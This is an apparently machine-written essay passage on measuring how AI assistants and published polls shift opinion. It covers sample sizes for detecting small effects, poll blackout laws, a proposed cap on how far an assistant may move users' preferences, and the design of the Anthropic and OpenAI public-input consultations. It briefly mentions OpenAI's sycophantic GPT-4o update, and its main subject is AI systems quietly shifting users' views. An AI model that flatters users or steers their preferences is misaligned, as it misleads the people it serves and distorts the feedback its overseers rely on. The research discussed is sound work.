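The most direct way to see such a drift is to measure an unexposed group. In the earlier election example, publishing 52 percent gave party A 52.6 percent of the vote, while an unexposed group would still be at 52.0, a gap of 0.6 points. Publishing an even split would have had no effect in this example, and the published figure was 2 points above that. Dividing 0.6 by 2 gives the feedback slope of 0.3.

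Detecting that gap is expensive. Suppose researchers accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people they need in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.526 \times 0.474 + 0.520 \times 0.480)}{(0.526 - 0.520)^2} \approx 109{,}000.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary at random. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

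| Support among unexposed and exposed people | People needed in each of two equal groups | Unexposed people needed if exposed people are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 52% and 64% | 260 | 140 |
| 52% and 55% | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| 52% and 53% | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| 52% and 52.6% | 109,000 | 54,000 |

A small study would detect a gap of 12 points, about the size of the largest chatbot effect in the British persuasion experiments. Researchers can also reduce the number of people they need by asking the same people before and after. If earlier answers account for 80 percent of the variation in later ones, detecting the smallest gap in the table requires about 22,000 people per group.

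The last column matters more as AI use spreads. If only one adult in 100 did not use an AI assistant, finding 54,000 non-users would mean screening 5.4 million people. They would also be a poor comparison group, because people who avoid a popular technology probably differ from users in other ways too. Researchers would do better to ask randomly chosen users to stop for a while. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment of this kind before the 2018 American elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

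Even people who give up an assistant will still read text written with AI and talk to friends who use it. If they absorb half the effect this way, the visible gap falls from 0.6 to 0.3 points and each group needs about 435,000 people. Tomašev and colleagues model a society in which everyone has a personal assistant, which they call a limiting case. Such a society would have no unexposed group, so it is easiest to measure one before a system becomes common.

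Companies can more easily compare two versions of the same assistant. For a company with tens of millions of users, 109,000 people per group is a small test. The comparison would show the effect of the versions' differences, but not any influence they share.

### Withholding or delaying results

Many governments try to limit the influence of polls by restricting their publication. The latest count, by the international opinion research associations WAPOR and ESOMAR (2023), covered 157 countries. It found that 46 percent limit the publication of polls before elections and another 15 percent do not permit election polls. Only 34 percent have election polls and no blackout period.

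*Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024) reports that the share of countries with poll blackouts rose from 20 percent in 1984 to 55 percent in 2017 before falling again. But the surveys covered different countries, and among countries in both of the last two surveys, little changed outside Latin America. Half of Latin America's blackouts last a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five of Europe's. Blackouts in the 2017 survey ranged from 1 to 150 days, according to *Freedom to Publish Public Opinion Research* (Carballo, Chung and Johnson). Ecuador banned new polls from midnight on 19 November 2026, ten days before its local elections (Silva, 2026, *Ecuador's Election Poll Ban Starts Tonight*).

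The best evidence for withholding results comes from the French overseas territories, where turnout rose once people voted before the result was known. That supports keeping near-certain results from people who have yet to vote. The case for banning ordinary polls is much weaker, because their measured effects are small and go in both directions. A ban before a close vote could also keep some people at home, since Bursztyn and colleagues found that close polls raised turnout in Geneva.

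The legal objection to bans is that they restrict free speech. ESOMAR and WAPOR's *Freedom to Conduct Opinion Polls* argues that they conflict with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, notes that international law accepts some restrictions to prevent the distortion of debate before an election, and compares these restrictions with limits on campaign spending. The *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* says that polls may significantly affect the vote and that countries should regulate them, but advises against excessively long bans.

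Bans can also be hard to enforce. The House of Lords committee was "not convinced of the case for introducing a ban", according to the British Polling Council. Research World reports that the committee thought a ban would increase the risks of misinformation and of leaks from private or foreign polls. Polls leaked from Belgium during France's 2017 election. Parties can still pay for private polls during a blackout, which gives them information that voters lack. A blackout also prevents new polls from contradicting the last one published before it starts. If someone had released an invented poll on the eve of Ecuador's ban, honest pollsters could not have published figures to rebut it.

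AI developers would lose very little from some kinds of withholding. A public consultation can hide its running totals until everyone has voted, because people don't need the totals to judge a proposal. A chatbot that collects opinions can ask for the user's view before giving its own. Developers can also delay a new version for a random group of users and survey both groups before the delayed group gets it. When OpenAI tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group of users, it could have asked both those users and others for their opinions on other subjects, as well as recording the test group's reactions to the model.

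### Limiting how far a system may move people

Developers could also limit the induced preference shift directly, as *Constructive Alignment* proposes. A developer would choose a baseline, meaning some other way of treating the user, and estimate what the user would come to want under it. Write $\Delta_t$ for the distance at time $t$ between the user's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline. The proposal sets two limits:

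$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}, \qquad \Delta_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_T \le B.$$

Suppose the developer measures preferences monthly, with $\delta_{\max}$ at 2 points and the total budget $B$ at 12. If an assistant moves someone by 1 point and the change lasts, that change uses 1 point of the budget every month, so the budget runs out after a year. To stay within the limit, the assistant would then have to bring the person back to the baseline, even if the person was glad of the change.

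Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to slow change, but it restricts only the distance from the baseline. An assistant could move someone the full 2 points in the first month. The formula also compares expected preferences, so an assistant that was equally likely to push a person 10 points in either direction would register as having no influence. Developers could fix these problems by limiting the change each month and measuring the spread of outcomes.

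Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose a student's support for a policy would be 52 out of 100 without any help, 58 after lessons with a human tutor, and 57 after lessons with an AI tutor. The AI's effect is 5 points compared with no help, which breaks the 2-point limit, but only 1 point compared with the human tutor, which is within it. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education and minimal intervention in some other settings. They accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

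Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a system, so developers would have to estimate the baseline from an unexposed group. A tighter limit requires a larger group. Detecting a shift of 2 points from 52 percent takes about 9,800 people per group, and a limit of 0.6 points would require the 109,000 mentioned earlier.

A cap may also block good influence. Kanwal and Tran also require that a system not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. But correcting an error still counts toward the cap if it changes what someone wants, so an assistant that talked a person out of a conspiracy theory could exceed it. Their paper is a sketch that does not specify the distance measure, the size of the cap or the baseline, and nobody has tested it on real users. The nearest evidence is the earlier recommender simulation, in which a recommender penalized for shifting tastes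 served users' initial tastes better but got less engagement.

### Recording what people had seen

A rating is easier to interpret if the data also show what the rater had seen beforehand. For a comparison of two chatbot answers, the data would include which model wrote them, how often the rater uses that model, and whether the rater had already discussed the topic with it. A company can easily record most of this for conversations on its own service, but much of what affects a rating happens elsewhere.

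Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE to follow what happens after a chat. If a student asks ChatGPT where to go on holiday, BITE prompts her to rate the conversation and then looks for a related event, such as a booking confirmation in her email. When it finds one, it asks whether the chat influenced her decision and whether she would now rate the chat differently. It also asks her to share her browsing history from between the two ratings, which stays in her browser unless she agrees.

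Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them again later. When they changed their trust rating for an answer, they mostly lowered it, often because they had checked other sources or gone back over their options. This suggests ratings collected straight after a chat may overstate how much people trust an answer once they have used it. But the trial was tiny, and the change in trust was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$). Participants gave six ratings of each chat, so one result at that level could easily be chance.

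BITE also intrudes on people's privacy, because it has to monitor their browsing and email. Those who refuse to share their history may differ from those who agree. A record of what people saw can't establish what caused a rating unless the material was assigned at random. Organisers of surveys and consultations can often arrange this by showing material in random order and saving the order.

### What participants saw in two public consultations

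In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants voted on short statements on a website called Polis. They could add their own only after voting on 30 others, or on all of them if there were fewer. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, say this requirement reduced duplicates and nonsense. It also led people to read many other proposals before writing one.

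The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of which drew directly on Anthropic's existing rules, and the first contributors would have read little else. The researchers think the examples are unlikely to have mattered, because 275 statements remained after moderation and mainly the first voters would have seen the examples. That is plausible but untested. Participants cast about 38 votes each, so if the site had chosen statements at random from the final 275, the average person would have seen about three of the examples, and only about 4 percent would have seen none. Early contributors may also have copied the examples' style or concerns, and later contributors may have copied the early ones.

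Leaving out the examples would have caused other problems, since people in pilot studies without them were often confused and made irrelevant proposals. Organisers could instead give randomly chosen groups different examples and compare the resulting rules, much as the Music Lab experiments compared separate worlds. With the same total number of participants, each group would have fewer votes per statement, so its results would be less precise.

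Small influences could matter because of how the researchers selected the rules. They sorted participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 85 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.7225 and is excluded, while one with 86 percent in both scores 0.74 and enters the training rules. For a statement close to the cut-off, a one-point shift caused by what people had just read would be enough to change whether it was included.

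The organisers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. They did so because their pilot without this filter had produced poor data, and because people need some idea of what a chatbot is to write rules for one. But the filter removed the people who came closest to being an unexposed group. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew survey from March 2023 in which 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the organisers may have excluded a large minority.

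Anthropic published the resulting rules, and the researchers released the anonymised votes and their code. In a memo, Anthropic describes being able to disclose a model's values in plain language as a benefit of the method. Disclosure lets outsiders check the organisers' choices. It also means participants in a later consultation may have read the rules or used a model trained on them.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how the company's models should behave, and compared their views with the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Participants did not read the Model Spec. They ranked four AI-written answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, explained their choices, scored criteria that OpenAI had written, and added their own. Three of the answers were meant to represent different realistic opinions, and GPT-4o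 wrote the fourth.

OpenAI describes no stage at which participants saw one another's rankings. That protects against herding, but people also couldn't learn from one another's reasons. They could rank only opinions that a model had written, although their written explanations and criteria gave them some room to object. A random group could answer the prompts in their own words before seeing any AI-written answers, which would show how much the choice of answers influenced participants. Reading and comparing those replies would take longer than counting rankings.

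Participants agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that OpenAI had asked to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. This is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the Model Spec was vague.

OpenAI released the dataset and adopted some changes to the Model Spec, but it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. Pollsters can check their results against an election, and asking participants this question is about the closest equivalent a consultation can have. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in further public input of this kind. Many future participants will have used models that earlier rounds helped to shape, so organisers will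 need to record which models each participant has used and for how long.
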